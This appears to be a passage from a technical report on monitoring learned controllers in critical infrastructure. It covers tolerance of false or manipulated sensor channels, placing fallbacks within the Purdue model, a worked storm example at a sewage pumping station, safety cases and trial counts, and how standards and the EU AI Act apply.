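The gain for total load is large because, in this model, any one of the eight channels is enough to recover it from past readings. That works only if the software has a very accurate model of how load spreads between cells. An operator also can't choose the total just because it is easier to protect, since the total may be normal while one cell is overloaded. It therefore suits an energy-saving target better than a limit on each cell.

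The advantage of a summary depends on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, using total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of cases, and using a single cell raised it in 56%. In networks arranged as a one-way chain, neither made a difference.

Trusted counters made a bigger difference. If people outside the network can influence phone reports but not the counters, the monitor has to account for false readings only in the phone-based channels.

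| Trusted counters | Tolerable number if any channel may be false | If only phone-based channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the number of faulty or manipulated channels the monitor can tolerate rises from 2 to 6, which is every phone-based channel in the model. The counters alone are enough to recover the whole state, so the monitor could ignore the phones. This protection disappears if someone compromises the base stations, because the counters can then no longer be trusted.

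Dividing channels into only trusted and untrusted is crude, so Al-Eryani also calculates how far outsiders could shift the phone-based readings before the monitor had to interrupt safe operation. The limit is about 0.13, on a scale where 1 means overload. One table also lists a shift of 1.0 as acceptable, but this contradicts both the text and the table's own numbers.

### Why the counts are fragile

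A small error in the plant model can make the tolerable number of false channels look much larger than it is. In the two-tank example, both sets of flow meters measure the total, *x₁ + x₂*, so they cannot show how much water is in each tank. Suppose engineers fit a model to past data and get *x₁ + x₂* for one set and *1.001x₁ + x₂* for the other. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 0.001 then gives *x₁*, so an exact test would indicate that the monitor can recover both levels with one false channel. But an error of 0.1 cubic metres in one total would become an error of 100 cubic metres in *x₁*, or one metre in the water level.

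Al-Eryani found this effect in the network model. Fitting the model to 400 samples left an error of about 0.14% in its description of how load spreads, and the tolerable number rose from 1 to 3, although the real network was no safer. The margin is a better measure. It is how strongly the least visible change in the state shows up in the remaining readings, and it rose only from 0.0757 to 0.0766. When Al-Eryani ignored any margin below 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct answer of 1.

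The margin an operator needs depends on the noise. If *v* is the largest total noise over the window of readings, *τ* the trigger, and *τ₀* the deviation up to which the learned controller should run without interruption, the condition is

*margin ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)*

With a trigger of 0.30 and uninterrupted running up to 0.20, noise of 0.03 requires a margin of 0.6, and noise of 0.1 requires a margin of 2.0. The tested network had a margin of 0.913, which is enough for the first noise level but not the second. Buyers should ask for the margin and the noise level along with any claimed number of tolerable false channels.

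The counts also come from a simplified linear model of a small network in which the same channels stay false throughout. Al-Eryani therefore makes claims about the mechanisms rather than the exact numbers. The assumption of fixed channels fits a stuck sensor well, but an intruder may move from one channel to another.

### Forced fallback as a loss of service

False readings can also trigger the fallback when the plant is safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) describes an oil and gas company where intruders manipulated a tank gauge and set off false alarms. It also describes a water facility where intruders tampered with pressure values and the community's service got worse. It does not mention learned control in either case, but a monitor that relied on such readings could take a controller out of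 use when it was working well.

One false temperature in a weather feed shared by many cooling plants could make them all switch back to their older, less efficient rules at once. Customers would notice the switch more directly in a service that depends on the learned controller to keep up with demand.

The 2*q* condition doesn't entirely remove this danger. A person who adds real load to a network can push it to the trigger, and switching to the fallback is then correct. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, the fallback kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per period in one cell, but not with five. The monitor's readings were correct throughout, so better sensors would not have helped, and the fallback needed more capacity.

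### Independent sensors and where to put them

A monitor with its own sensor can catch a false reading that misleads the controller. Many process plants instead share sensors between control and the protective system, according to Emerson Automation Experts, a blog by an equipment maker. Sharing saves money and wiring, but one frozen sensor can affect both systems. For the water tank, a float switch near the overflow would be a cheap independent sensor, but staff would need to test it and leave it working afterwards.

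Adding more software that reads the same sensors gives little protection against false readings. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When false readings misled the agents consistently, the lowest score was 0.48, although the load had gone far beyond its safe limit. An ensemble has the same weakness because all its networks receive the same input. Zhang's disagreement score rose strongly with noisy readings, but a false reading that looks ordinary may not raise it.

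Trusted sensors sometimes work better close together than spread out. In Al-Eryani's ring, two trusted counters in neighbouring cells raised the tolerable number to 2, while two in opposite cells left it at 1. This is probably due to the ring's symmetry. A wave of extra and missing load that is zero at one cell is also zero at the opposite cell, so counters in those cells both miss it, but it can't be zero at two neighbouring cells. The best positions could be far apart on another network, so engineers have to calculate them for each one.

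Physical checks add protection without new hardware. They work best when at least one reading in the balance comes from a meter that the suspected fault or intruder can't affect.

### Acting on every possible state

When sensors disagree, the monitor can check every state that fits the readings instead of choosing one. If a tank's level could be 3.2 or 3.9 m and the trigger is 3.6 m, the monitor switches to the fallback, because the higher level might be the true one. Al-Eryani calls this a set-valued monitor. It can't miss a dangerous state if the readings have no noise and no more channels are false than assumed. When there is noise, the guarantee holds only as often as the software keeps the true state in the set of possible states.

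Al-Eryani compared five monitors in one simulated case with manipulated readings. The safe limit was a deviation of 1.

| Monitor's rule | Fallback begins | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one possible state, in the worst case the wrong one | Never | 52.9 |
| Find the best average fit to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switch as soon as more than one state is possible | Step 5 | 0.23 |
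| Switch when the worst possible state passes the trigger | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Same, but with an out-of-date estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The set-valued monitor let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first ambiguity. The ordinary average fit also stayed safe and switched even later, so this case shows only that the set-valued method adds a guarantee, not that it performs better. The last row shows the effect of delay. The software needs several readings to work out the plant's state, and by then the state has changed, so the software must project each possible state forward to the present.

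Sensor errors are much easier to handle when they have a known limit. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops monitors, with proofs, that account for sensor uncertainty and imperfect actuators. If a sensor in the one-variable example could be wrong by at most 0.3, lowering the trigger from 3.26 to 2.96 would cover the error, but the error of a stuck or manipulated sensor has no such limit.

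Switching to the fallback doesn't solve the problem if it uses the same false reading. Tan and colleagues therefore look for a control action that is safe in every possible state. If the tank's level could be either 1.1 or 3.9 m and the lower limit is 1.0 m, filling risks an overflow and draining risks running out. Matching the pump's flow to metered use would hold the level steady in either case while someone inspects the tank. An unstable process may have no such safe action. If the deviation in the one-variable example could be either 4 or −4, any push that helps in one case makes the other worse.

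The calculation can also be slow. If five of 40 channels may be false, there are 658,008 possible groups of five to consider. Al-Eryani concedes that the preprint's method of reconstructing the state is too slow for a network control loop, which allows between 10 milliseconds and one second. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Tan and colleagues, splits the problem into smaller parts to reduce the computation.

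### Limiting repeated fallback

A minimum dwell time between switches prevents rapid oscillation but does little against repeated false triggers. The eight-second minimum in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, for example, would still allow up to 450 switches an hour. Operators also need to limit how often the learned controller may return, without ever blocking a switch to the fallback. The fourth trigger in an hour could be real even if the first three were false.

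Even a limit on how often the learned controller can resume after a fallback gives false readings more influence. Suppose each false trigger keeps the fallback running for ten minutes. Three triggers would then interrupt learned control for half an hour. If the third also locks out the learned controller until an engineer arrives four hours later, the interruption lasts more than four hours in total. A lockout is still sensible for a faulty controller, so the software should first check whether the controller or a sensor caused the triggers.

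If the trusted sensors can recover the safety-relevant quantity by themselves, operators can restrict the learned controller when only untrusted sensors raise an alarm, and use the trusted sensors to decide whether to switch it off. Without enough trusted sensors, the monitor has to treat every alarm as possibly real, which causes some needless fallback.

Recording which channel triggered each switch would help engineers find a bad sensor before it causes many more switches. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months. Staff often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, but they did not enter the faults in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it had failed.

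## Where the parts sit in a control-system architecture

A fallback is useful only if it still runs when the learned model, its server or the network between them has failed. Engineers must therefore decide which computer runs each part of the protective chain and which one has final control of the equipment. They usually describe the options with the Purdue model, which divides industrial systems into layers. It was developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s, and CISA says it is still widely accepted.

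### The levels of the Purdue model

In a sewage pumping station, for example, sewage and rainwater collect in an underground chamber, and pumps lift them to a treatment works.

Level 0 consists of the devices that measure or act on the process, here a level sensor and the pump motors. Level 1 is the local controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads the sensor and commands the pumps several times a second. Level 2 is the software that supervises the station, including the operator's screen. Level 3 serves the whole site or utility and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where staff handle email, budgets and contracts. Many companies put a buffer network called a demilitarised zone between levels 3 and 4 so office computers can't connect directly to control equipment.

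| Level | At the pumping station | Typical time scale | Parts of the protective chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motors | Continuous | None, but all parts depend on its readings |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Milliseconds to a second | Switching rule, fallback policy |
| 2: local supervisory | Station software | Seconds to minutes | Fast shift detector, operator display |
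| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian, model server | Minutes to hours | Learned model, uncertainty estimate, slow shift detector, log |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Offices, links to vendors | Hours to months | Retraining, later review |
| Outside the levels | Float switch with its own wiring | Under a second | Safety instrumented system |

The times are rough. CISA gives none for the levels and notes that timing requirements vary a good deal between sectors.

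Levels closer to the equipment have shorter deadlines, while data and computing power are easier to supply at higher levels. The learned model needs weather forecasts and months of readings, so it runs at level 3. The uncertainty estimate runs on the same server because it uses the same networks and inputs, and the server can send the score with each proposed pump setting. A shift detector on that server would fail whenever the server did, so the fast shift checks run at level 2. Comparisons of this month with earlier months are less urgent and need the historian.

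The switching rule and the fallback belong in the PLC because it is the last computer between any command and the pumps. If the fallback ran at level 3, one broken cable could cut off both the learned controller and the fallback. The PLC treats a setting from level 3 as a request and carries it out only if it is recent, lies within fixed limits and arrives while the water is below the trigger level. If a small model runs on the PLC itself, the fallback needs a separate processor, because a crash could otherwise stop both.

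### The safety instrumented system

A safety instrumented system is a separate protective system with its own sensor, logic and means of acting. In a chemical plant, it might be a set of pressure sensors and a dedicated controller that closes a valve. At the pumping station, it is a float switch 3.5 m above the chamber floor. When the water lifts the float, a relay bypasses the PLC and starts both regular pumps and a reserve pump.

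The fallback keeps the service running after the learned controller loses control. If the process still crosses a limit, the safety instrumented system acts, often by stopping the process. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback well before that limit, and engineers should calculate the trigger point as if the safety instrumented system did not exist. Otherwise, a stuck float in that system would remove a margin the fallback was relying on.

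The safety instrumented system can send readings to the log, but neither the learned controller nor the monitor should be able to change the safety system's limits or switch it off. CISA lists the bypassing of safety processes as a significant risk of bringing AI into operational technology. Functional-safety standards set the detailed requirements for safety instrumented systems.

### A storm at the pumping station

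Suppose the chamber has a surface area of 50 square metres and overflows into a river when the water reaches 4.0 m. Each regular pump can remove 3 cubic metres a minute. Every five minutes, the learned controller sends the PLC a pumping rate. It saves money by letting the chamber fill while electricity is expensive. The fallback is an ordinary rule in the PLC that runs both pumps at full speed until the chamber is nearly empty.

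Engineers calculate the trigger from the worst storm on record, which brought 8 cubic metres a minute for 20 minutes. That is 2 cubic metres a minute more than both pumps can remove together, so the level would rise 0.8 m even with the fallback running. If the learned controller had stopped the pumps, they may need a minute to reach full speed, and the level would rise another 0.16 m in that minute. So the trigger can be no higher than 3.04 m, and the engineers set it at 3.0 m.

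At 21:10 one summer evening, the level is 2.24 m. The learned controller is pumping 2 cubic metres a minute, which matches the inflow, and its plan keeps that rate until cheap electricity starts at 22:00. A cloudburst then triples the inflow to 6 cubic metres a minute, and the level starts to rise by 8 cm a minute.

By 21:12, the water level is 16 cm above the model's prediction, and the detector at level 2 raises an alarm. The station software restricts the learned controller by setting the PLC's minimum pumping rate to 3 cubic metres a minute. A warning appears on the operator's screen. At 21:15 and 21:20, the server still proposes a rate of 2, because all the networks in its ensemble predict that the rain is about to stop. The PLC rejects these proposals and keeps pumping at 3, so the water level now rises by 6 cm a minute.

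When the level reaches 3.0 m at 21:22, the PLC stops accepting settings from the server and runs both pumps at full speed, which holds the level just above 3.0 m. The operator's screen shows why the PLC took over, the state of the pumps, the time left before an overflow if the rain gets heavier, and the float switch as the next safeguard. The operator doesn't need to approve anything, but phones the treatment works to warn of the high flow. The rain eases at 21:40 and the level begins to fall. The learned controller stays off until an engineer has read the log.

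The chamber would have overflowed at 21:32 without any protection and shortly before 21:39 with the restriction alone. If the PLC had failed to switch at 21:22, the water would have lifted the float at about 21:30, and three pumps would have brought the level down.

The log must record the readings, every proposal with its uncertainty score, the alarms and which proposals the PLC rejected, for the review next morning. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps and giving the AI system its own identity in the log, so that reviewers can tell its commands from those of a person or an ordinary program. The clocks at all levels also have to agree, or reviewers could get the order of events wrong.

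The reviewers find that the largest inflow in the training data was 4 cubic metres a minute, that the uncertainty score stayed low throughout, and that the restriction delayed the trigger by only two and a half minutes. Switching fully at 21:12 would have kept the level near 2.4 m. If the two pumps draw 30 kW and electricity costs €0.10 more per kilowatt-hour before 22:00, running them at full speed for those 48 minutes costs at most €2.40 extra. Because a false alarm costs so little here, the detector's alarm should start the fallback directly. A restriction makes more sense where switching is expensive or disruptive.

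### Lost links and lost servers

Readings travel up through the levels, and settings travel down. Each link can fail separately.

| What fails | What stops arriving | What the station does |
|---|---|---|
| Model server, or its link to the station | New pumping rates | Keeps the last rate for ten minutes, then runs the fallback |
| Link between the PLC and the station software | Pumping rates and restrictions, and readings on the operator's screen | Runs the fallback; the screen marks its readings as out of date |
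| Link to the business network | Weather forecasts, copies of the log | Restricts the learned controller; stores the log until the link returns |
| PLC | All normal control of the pumps | The float switch guards against overflow until staff arrive |

The server gives each rate a ten-minute expiry time, which allows for one missed update. Keeping an old rate that long would be dangerous without the trigger, because in the worst storm, with the pumps removing 2 cubic metres a minute, the level would rise by 1.2 m in ten minutes. But the PLC checks the level several times a second whether or not the server is running, so losing the server mainly reduces efficiency.

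The detector should send an "all normal" signal every few seconds, and the PLC should treat a missing signal as an alarm. Otherwise, the PLC cannot distinguish a failed detector from one that has found nothing wrong.

Traffic across the boundary with the business network is also a security problem. CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data outward and the AI system has no lasting inward connection, because an intruder could use one to reach the equipment. It also recommends one-way transfer for data sent to the business network. This works well for logs, retraining and maintenance advice, but a one-way outward link cannot bring in a weather forecast. A computer in the demilitarised zone can fetch the forecast and check its format and range. The model server then collects the file from there, so nobody outside has to open a connection into the control network.

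### What the official guidance leaves open

CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Where AI changes control logic directly, they recommend points where a person can step in, based on a safety threshold, an alternative sensor or a change in the system's state. A pumping station, for example, could require a person's approval before the learned controller stops the last running pump.

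CISA wants purchase contracts to give operators the power to disable AI features. Some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so CISA tells buyers to ask whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. Buyers should also test that the ordinary control program keeps running with the AI feature off, because otherwise disabling the feature removes the fallback too.

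The guide gives its firmest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can produce plausible but false information. It places their typical use at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on exported data. A language model could therefore draft a summary of the storm from a copy of the log, but it should not decide when the learned controller may resume control.

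The guide does not explain how to set the thresholds. Its worked example is a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan sets numerical business goals, such as 25% less downtime, and caps network bandwidth use at 80%, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare". Elsewhere, CISA sensibly tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, but it gives no acceptable ratio. It also does not specify how quickly a fallback must act or which level should run the monitor.

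A guide for every sector could not supply the numbers, because the 3.0 m trigger depends on the chamber, the pumps and the worst storm on record. But the agencies could have described the calculation, which is much the same for a tank, a transformer or a cooling plant. The guide is also somewhat unclear about what counts as a non-AI system, since it classes PLC routines and some safety instrumented systems as AI without machine learning. The term "non-AI" presumably refers to automation that does not learn.

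CISA expects that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set-points to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. But anomaly detectors can miss familiar-looking faults, so operators should keep the fixed limits and add anomaly detection alongside them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which adapts its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile, announced in April in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), is intended to cover deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and to allow for old equipment spread over many sites. The note's examples include plant monitoring that watches for conditions outside "verified regions of validity", and optimisation software that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions while alerting its human supervisors.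 These match the shift detector, the fallback and the handover, but the note sets out no methods or thresholds.

No draft of the profile seems to have appeared since. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists it as a concept note. The general framework is also under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, so the profile may have to adapt to changes in it. The profile is separate from the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST (2025) released as a preliminary draft and which covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and countering attacks that use AI.

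### Slower and faster systems

A person at the pumping station has minutes to respond, but grid planners often have hours, and the AI4REALNET project has built its framework largely around human decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues divide the work into eight functions: determine the context, anticipate events, assist the operator, interact with the operator, select the mode of interaction, learn from the operator, verify compliance with regulations, and check the AI's behaviour. Checking the AI's behaviour is similar to monitoring, and selecting the mode is similar to applying a switching rule. The framework does not specify which computer performs each function, so engineers could combine it with the Purdue levels.

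The operator and the AI can interact in three modes. In the first, the AI gathers information and may suggest options, but the operator carries out every action. In the second, both can decide and act, and each must track what the other is doing. In the third, the AI runs simple routines that the operator combines to complete a task. If a fault occurs in the third mode, the system must be able to return to lower levels of automation, where the operator has the most detailed control.

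This fallback gives the operator the most detailed work just after something has gone wrong. That is reasonable when the next decision is hours away, but during the cloudburst the operator would have had at most 22 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and take over the pumps. An automatic fallback needs to come first when time is that short. The framework also includes a regulatory officer who checks final decisions against standards, which would be practical for plans and later reviews but not during a storm.

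The case study gives little evidence about the second and third modes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, the tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, but this tool offers only the first mode. They say it still needs uncertainty quantification and measures of robustness and reliability. The case study shows only that the framework can describe an existing tool and list what the tool lacks, although they present it as a demonstration of the framework's effectiveness.

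Mobile networks are at the other extreme. Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) is an architecture that lets operators combine base-station equipment and software from different suppliers. According to Al-Eryani, its RAN Intelligent Controller hosts third-party applications that adjust the network in a control loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. If a person took 30 seconds to approve an action, the loop would run 30 to 3,000 times in the meantime. Al-Eryani writes that even the software doesn't have time to explain a decision while it runs.

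People can still set limits in advance and review the log, but the monitor and fallback have to work inside the control loop without human intervention. The pumping station keeps its learned controller two levels above the PLC, while an O-RAN application may be learned software from an outside company that acts directly on the network. Several O-RAN applications can run at once and interfere with each other. For example, an energy-saving application might switch off a cell just as a load-balancing application moves users to it. The O-RAN architecture has rules for settling such conflicts, but Al-Eryani notes that they do not check whether the chosen action suits the network's current state.

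Al-Eryani finds the same gap in the O-RAN security specifications. They cover whether an application is authorised and whether anyone has tampered with a model or its training data, but an authorised application with an intact model can still send harmful commands indefinitely. NIST's *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026), a draft open for comment until 2 November, shows how equipment that meets those specifications supports general cybersecurity goals. Security managers can use the profile, but an operator would still have to add a monitor and a fallback.

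### Cloud-hosted models

The Purdue model assumes that data moves up and down one level at a time, which cloud services often don't do. A sensor with its own mobile connection can send readings straight to a vendor's data centre, where a model calculates a new setting and returns it to the PLC. The setting then bypasses levels 2 and 3 and any checks that run there. CISA also warns that putting AI into cloud-based supervisory systems can add delays and new security risks.

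This is a good objection to using the levels as a map of the network, but a weaker one to using them to decide which computer makes the final decision, because a PLC can check a setting from the cloud as it would check one from level 3. Google's cooling controller had a local check of this kind. Outages matter more than delays, since a tenth of a second hardly matters when settings change every five minutes. A cloud service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, long enough to miss about 105 settings, and a storm that floods the chamber may also bring down the connection. The station can keep operating through such an outage if the switching rule and fallback are in the PLC.

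Official guidance is starting to cover the cloud. In September 2026, NIST released a new draft of its security guide for operational technology, with comments open until 30 November. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the bulletin announcing the draft, lists additions on water systems, on connecting industrial devices to the cloud, and on zero trust, in which a system verifies every request whatever network it comes from. Zero trust is consistent with a PLC that accepts nothing automatically, but the PLC still has to check each pumping rate against the water level.

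The US Department of Energy also has a voluntary cloud security profile for the energy sector. *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, a guide by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that the profile names the mandatory security standards for the North American grid only once. Utilities therefore have to work out for themselves how the profile relates to those standards.

A cloud host can also change the model without anyone visiting the site. If the vendor installs a new version, the uncertainty threshold that engineers set for the old one may no longer be valid. The contract should require notice before each update, and the server should send the model's version number with every setting. The PLC could then reject settings from a version the utility has not tested.

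## Evidence, standards and legal duties

Before a utility accepts a new model version or any learned controller, it needs evidence that the protective chain will work. Engineers in safety-critical industries often present such evidence in a safety case, which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper recommends safety cases for AI because traditional safety engineering assumes that a system behaves deterministically, that its operating conditions are well defined and that a person can take over. A learned controller can violate all three assumptions.

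### An assurance argument for the pumping station

A short safety case for the sewage pumping station starts with one hazard: the learned controller pumps too little during a storm, and sewage overflows into the river.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: the PLC takes over when the water reaches 3.0 m, whatever the server proposes | Tests of the PLC with wrong, late and missing settings | A stuck level sensor |
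| Fallback: both pumps then keep the level below 4.0 m in the worst storm on record | The inflow calculation, and pump flows measured at full speed | Worn pumps, or a heavier storm |
| Operator: the learned controller stays off until an engineer has found the cause | Drill records and the access log | Pressure to save electricity, or nobody on duty |

Writing down each claim makes weak ones easier to find. For example, someone might first write that the operator will start the reserve pump if a regular pump fails. If the regular pump fails at 3.0 m, just as the worst storm begins, a reserve pump of the same capacity would have to be running within about 3 minutes and 20 seconds to prevent an overflow. That is too little time to rely on a person, so the PLC should start the reserve pump automatically.

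The last column lists reasons a claim could be false, which *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) calls defeaters. The paper describes an approach in which confidence in the argument grows as engineers rule out more defeaters. It also says a safety case must show that an uncertainty monitor detects the unfamiliar inputs that raise the risk, accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

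One defeater for ensemble monitors is that networks can disagree when several actions are equally good. If a station's two pumps are identical, half the networks might start the first and half the second, causing a false alarm. To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues take the disagreement in the current state and subtract the disagreement in the most similar familiar state. They tested the method in a simple grid world, so a utility would still need evidence from its own plant.

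### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of dangerous states. The chance that it catches all of them in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a monitor has no misses in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. With no misses in 300 trials, the bound is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no misses. One miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further misses.

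IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels. If a function is needed no more than once a year, its level depends on its average probability of failing when needed. The last column of the table gives the number of failure-free trials that would show, with 95% confidence, that this probability is below the level's upper limit.

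| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The limits apply to the whole function, which here includes the level sensor, the PLC and the pumps. Trials alone are not enough to achieve a level, because the standard also sets design and development requirements to prevent faults that tests may miss.

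For functions needed more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 1, the least strict, allows at most one in 100,000 hours. The imperfect monitor in the earlier example left 0.69 hazardous events a year, or one in about 12,700 hours, which is roughly eight times the Level 1 limit.

A utility that needs an integrity level should therefore base its claim on the fixed trigger and the PLC, and treat the ensemble as extra protection. Rueß and Burton consider this approach suitable only for a small class of systems, because it does not support full autonomy or continued learning. A pumping station needs neither, so these limits have little effect on it.

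The trials also have to be independent and come from the conditions that matter. Three hundred readings from one storm are closer to one trial than to 300. At three severe storms a year, collecting 300 real trials would take a century. Ten storms without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 26%. Most trials therefore have to be simulated.

### Why unknown shifts escape the sample

The 3/*n* bound holds only if future conditions resemble the test conditions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, makes this point about statistical evidence in general. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

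Suppose a share *u* of dangerous states occurs in conditions that the tests left out, and the monitor misses all of them. The bound then becomes

*miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u*

With 3,000 failure-free trials and *u* = 2%, the bound is 2.1%. Ten times as many trials would lower it only to 2.01%. A utility cannot estimate *u* from the trials either, because they include none of the missing conditions. It can reduce *u* by thinking of more scenarios, but records from before electric heating became widespread could not have shown how it would change demand.

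TR 5469 suggests testing rare, high-impact events more often than they occur in reality. Engineers should then report each condition separately, because a combined miss rate would no longer match the mix of conditions in service. With a fixed physical trigger, the PLC takes over at 3.0 m whether the cause is a cloudburst, a blocked pipe or a bad forecast, so the monitor claim doesn't require a list of every cause. The fallback claim still depends on a known worst storm.

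### Tests before and during service

The safest first test is to run the learned controller alongside the old rules, giving it live readings but only logging its proposals. Engineers can then count false alarms and see which proposals the PLC would have rejected. However, this test doesn't show the results of the learned controller's own actions. The old rules might keep the chamber at 0.8 m on a day when the learned controller would have let it fill to 2.2 m, so the log contains few states near the trigger.

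Replaying past emergencies can fill some of this gap. Engineers should feed the recorded inflow, rather than the recorded level, into a simulation of the chamber, so that the water level responds to what the learned controller does. They also have to exclude the replayed storms from the training data, or the test would measure what the model had memorized.

Engineers can test the claims about sensors, links and equipment by injecting faults. They can freeze the level reading, cut the connection to the server or send settings with an old timestamp, then check how the PLC responds. In simulation, they can also combine faults that would be dangerous to create at the station, such as a stuck sensor and a failed pump during a storm. TR 5469 recommends validating the simulator as well, and using physical tests to find effects such as hardware delays. At the pumping station, a simulator whose pumps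 reached full speed instantly would put the highest safe trigger at 3.20 m instead of 3.04 m.

Fallback drills use the real pumps and staff. On a wet day, an engineer can disconnect the model server, time the switch to the fallback, and check whether the operator notices and whether anyone returns control to the learned model without finding the cause. At one drill a month, it would take almost two and a half years to complete the 29 failure-free trials in the first row of the integrity table, and the drills would count only if they resembled real emergencies.

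Updating the learned model makes part of the evidence obsolete. The drills and PLC tests still count if the PLC program and the pumps are unchanged, but the false-alarm rate and uncertainty threshold need new tests. In Shamseldein's grid simulations, networks trained on the same data differed widely in how often they needed the fallback. A new controller may also let the chamber fill higher, so the fallback has to act more often. Utilities can run a fixed set of replays and fault tests on every version, and should withhold some of these tests from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

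### Voluntary standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so companies cannot comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. Its most useful contribution is a scheme for sorting AI by role. The table shows how the roles would probably apply at the pumping station.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | A learned detector that the safety case relies on to start the fallback |
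| A2 | Supports the safety function without deciding | A diagnostic tool for the safety system |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety function | A tool that helps write the PLC program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned pump controller, which changes how often the fallback has to act |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A language model that summarises a copy of the log |

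A second scale rates the technology. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, where additional methods can close the gap. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A Class III detector therefore has no accepted route into the safety function, and neither does a Class III pump controller at level C. The utility would have to choose a technology that it can test more fully, or separate the controller well enough to reach level D. For levels A to C, the scheme assumes that all learning ends before the system enters service.

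TR 5469 supports the basic design of a monitor with a simpler backup, and prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on improving the AI. If the monitor also uses AI, engineers have to justify how independent it is of the main controller. The report also warns against limits so tight that the learned component merely imitates the limiter, because the utility would then gain nothing from using AI.

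A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and it seems not to have advanced since. Once published, the specification will be voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires it. The guidance from CISA and NIST is also voluntary.

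### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, which is legally binding, classes AI systems as high-risk if their providers intend them as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. The Omnibus's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or better performance.

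Guidance on the boundary is still in draft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also limit the category to systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
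| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to monitored traffic | Traffic analysis that does not directly change signals |
| Water | Pressure sensing in the distribution network | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance while independent safety systems keep working |

The examples do not settle whether the learned pump controller is high-risk. Its purpose is to save money on electricity, which would count as optimisation under the draft. But if it failed in a storm, sewage could damage property, and the new definition also covers components whose failure is dangerous. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A good fallback may therefore help to keep the controller out of the high-risk category and so free it from the duty to be robust. By contrast, a learned detector that starts the fallback would probably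 count as high-risk, because its purpose is protection.

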